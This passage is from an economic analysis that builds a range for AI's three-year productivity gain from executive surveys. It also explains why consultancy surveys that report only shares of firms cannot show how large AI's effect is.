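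A forecast for a whole economy must be reduced once more, by an amount that is hard to estimate. Some firms will use AI to win customers from rivals, as French manufacturers did with robots, yet only about 3% of executives expected AI to lower their sales per employee. If a third of the top band's gains came at the expense of other surveyed firms that did not foresee it, the average would be too high by a third of 0.9, or 0.3 points.

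### What could make the forecast too low

Executives may have assumed that AI would improve more slowly than it does. In the four-country survey, 69% of firms were using AI and 75% expected to use it within three years. But the share of British firms using it had risen from 61% to 71% in less than a year. In the summer 2026 round, which covered nearly 9,000 executives in seven countries, 78% of firms were already using AI. Three of those countries were new to the survey, so the averages aren't strictly comparable, but executives probably underestimated how fast AI would spread.

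Expectations of the productivity gain have risen too. British executives raised theirs from 1.5% to 1.9% during 2025, and the average forecast rose from 0.46% a year in the winter round to about 0.6% in the summer 2026 round. Both increases are between a quarter and a third. The share of British executives who did not use AI at work fell from 45% to 25% during 2025, and this greater familiarity could have made their forecasts more accurate, or just more enthusiastic.

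Executives' forecasts have been too low before. British firms' sales grew about twice as fast from 2016 to 2018 as they had forecast, American finance executives did not foresee the recovery of 2021, and most of the Finnish companies in Honko's survey said their investments usually beat their forecasts. The first two cases concern total sales after a shock, and the third relies on companies' accounts of their own record.

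No survey from the computer, ERP or cloud waves shows executives underestimating a productivity gain. That is weak evidence that they never did, because hardly any survey recorded a percentage forecast, and Accenture's had no answer option for companies that got more than they expected.

Executives may also be slow to notice a gain. Fortune reports an estimate by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis that American productivity had grown by 1.9% more than expected since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. American executives perceived a gain from AI of less than 0.3% over about the same period. The estimate doesn't show that AI caused any of the extra growth, but if AI caused a third of it, the effect was more than twice what executives perceived.

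The forecast leaves out new firms. Yotzov and colleagues point out that their samples can't include firms that have yet to open, and that Americans have been starting businesses much faster since 2021 than before the pandemic. A new firm can organise its work around AI from the start, just as some factories were designed around electric motors. If firms founded during the forecast period employ 5% of workers by the end of it, and AI makes those firms 10% more productive than they would otherwise have been, they would add 0.5 percentage points to the national gain. The 5% and 10% are invented, but they illustrate how a small group of firms could matter as much as the whole correction for overestimation.

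Gains may also arrive after the third year. *千亿美元砸向AI为何未能提升生产率* (高, 2026), a Chinese news article on the productivity paradox, quotes the Stanford economist Nicholas Bloom, who helped run the four-country survey. Bloom said that steam engines, electric motors, computers and the internet had almost no effect on the wider economy in their first five years, and that major technologies usually take more than ten years to have a substantial effect. A three-year forecast can therefore be correct but of little use for predicting the following decade, and multiplying 0.46% by ten would be a poor way to forecast 2035.

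### The resulting range

The table combines the assumptions for firms that already exist. The middle forecast is 1.45% × 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.87%. The last column shows how the forecast changes when one assumption moves to its low or high value and the others stay at their middle values.

| Assumption | Low | Middle | High | Three-year gain if only this changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average expected gain, after recoding the bands | 0.94% | 1.45% | 2.08% | 0.6% to 1.2% |
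| Share that shows up in sales and employment in time | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.7% to 1.1% |
| Share of the expected gain that arrives | 0.3 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.3% to 1.2% |
| Increase because AI improves faster than executives assumed | × 1 | × 1 | × 1.25 | 0.9% to 1.1% |
| All four together | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.6% | |

A reasonable forecast is a gain of 0.9% over three years (0.3% a year), with a likely range of 0.3% to 1.2%. The gain would reach the outer limits of 0.2% or 2.6% only if every assumption were wrong in the same direction. This is possible because a shared cause, such as a sudden improvement in AI, could affect several assumptions at once.

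The third assumption could lower the forecast the most, and it has the weakest evidence. A reader who thinks AI resembles a digital transformation more than the cloud should forecast about 0.3%, while one who trusts the executives' record on sales forecasts should forecast about 1.2%.

The result is also a forecast of what executives' own sales and employment figures will show, which may not match AI's true effect. Weighting each country by its workforce raises the starting average to about 1.9% and would raise the middle forecast to 1.1%.

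Early results are compatible with the middle forecast. In the summer 2026 round, executives said AI had been adding about 0.2% a year, and British firms' perceived gain over the past three years rose about 0.2 points during 2026. Both figures are executives' opinions, so they can't confirm the forecast, but a perceived gain that stayed at 0.1% a year would have been evidence against it.

### Surveys that report only shares

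None of this works for most commercial surveys, such as McKinsey's annual survey, because they don't record the size of the gain. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports that large organisations are using many more AI agents. According to FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026*, 37% of respondents attributed at least some of their organisation's operating profit to AI. About 6% were "high performers", who attributed at least 5% of profit to AI and called its impact significant.

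These shares fit very different average effects. The next table gives two invented sets of firms that would produce exactly the same headlines.

| Group | Share of respondents | Profit due to AI, first set | Profit due to AI, second set |
|---|---|---|---|
| High performers | 6% | 5% | 30% |
| Others reporting an effect | 31% | 0.1% | 4% |
| No effect | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | 0.3% | 3.0% |

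The second average is nine times the first, and the survey can't distinguish them.

Knowing how much AI added to profit is not enough to calculate how much it raised productivity. Take a company with sales of £100 million, wages of £30 million and profit of £10 million, of which AI contributed 5%, or £500,000. If the money came from extra sales that cost nothing to supply, AI raised sales per employee by about 0.5%. If it came from employing fewer people, AI cut staff and raised sales per employee by about 1.7% each. If it came from switching to a cheaper electricity supplier, sales per employee did not change.

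Benaich (2026) notes in *AI adoption in 2026* that McKinsey had 1,719 respondents in 97 countries and weighted their answers by each country's share of world output. The respondents therefore aren't a sample of firms in any one economy, either. More than a third worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

Surveys that ask whether AI has met a goal have the same problem. According to TechSpot, a survey of chief executives by Teneo, a public relations firm, found that fewer than half of AI projects had delivered a return on investment. The median small firm in the finance executives' survey planned to spend about 0.1% of a typical firm's sales per employee on AI in 2026, so extra profit of just over 0.1% of sales would count as a return, and so would extra profit of 10%. CFOtech US's *KPMG survey finds leaders keep AI spending despite recession* (2026) says 64% of organisations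 reported "meaningful business value" from AI, which is an even vaguer threshold because each executive decides what is meaningful.

Multiplying either share by an assumed gain would give a number, but all the information about the size of the gain would come from the assumption. To support a forecast, the consultancies would have to ask each firm what percentage change in sales per employee it expects from AI, and publish how many firms gave each answer.
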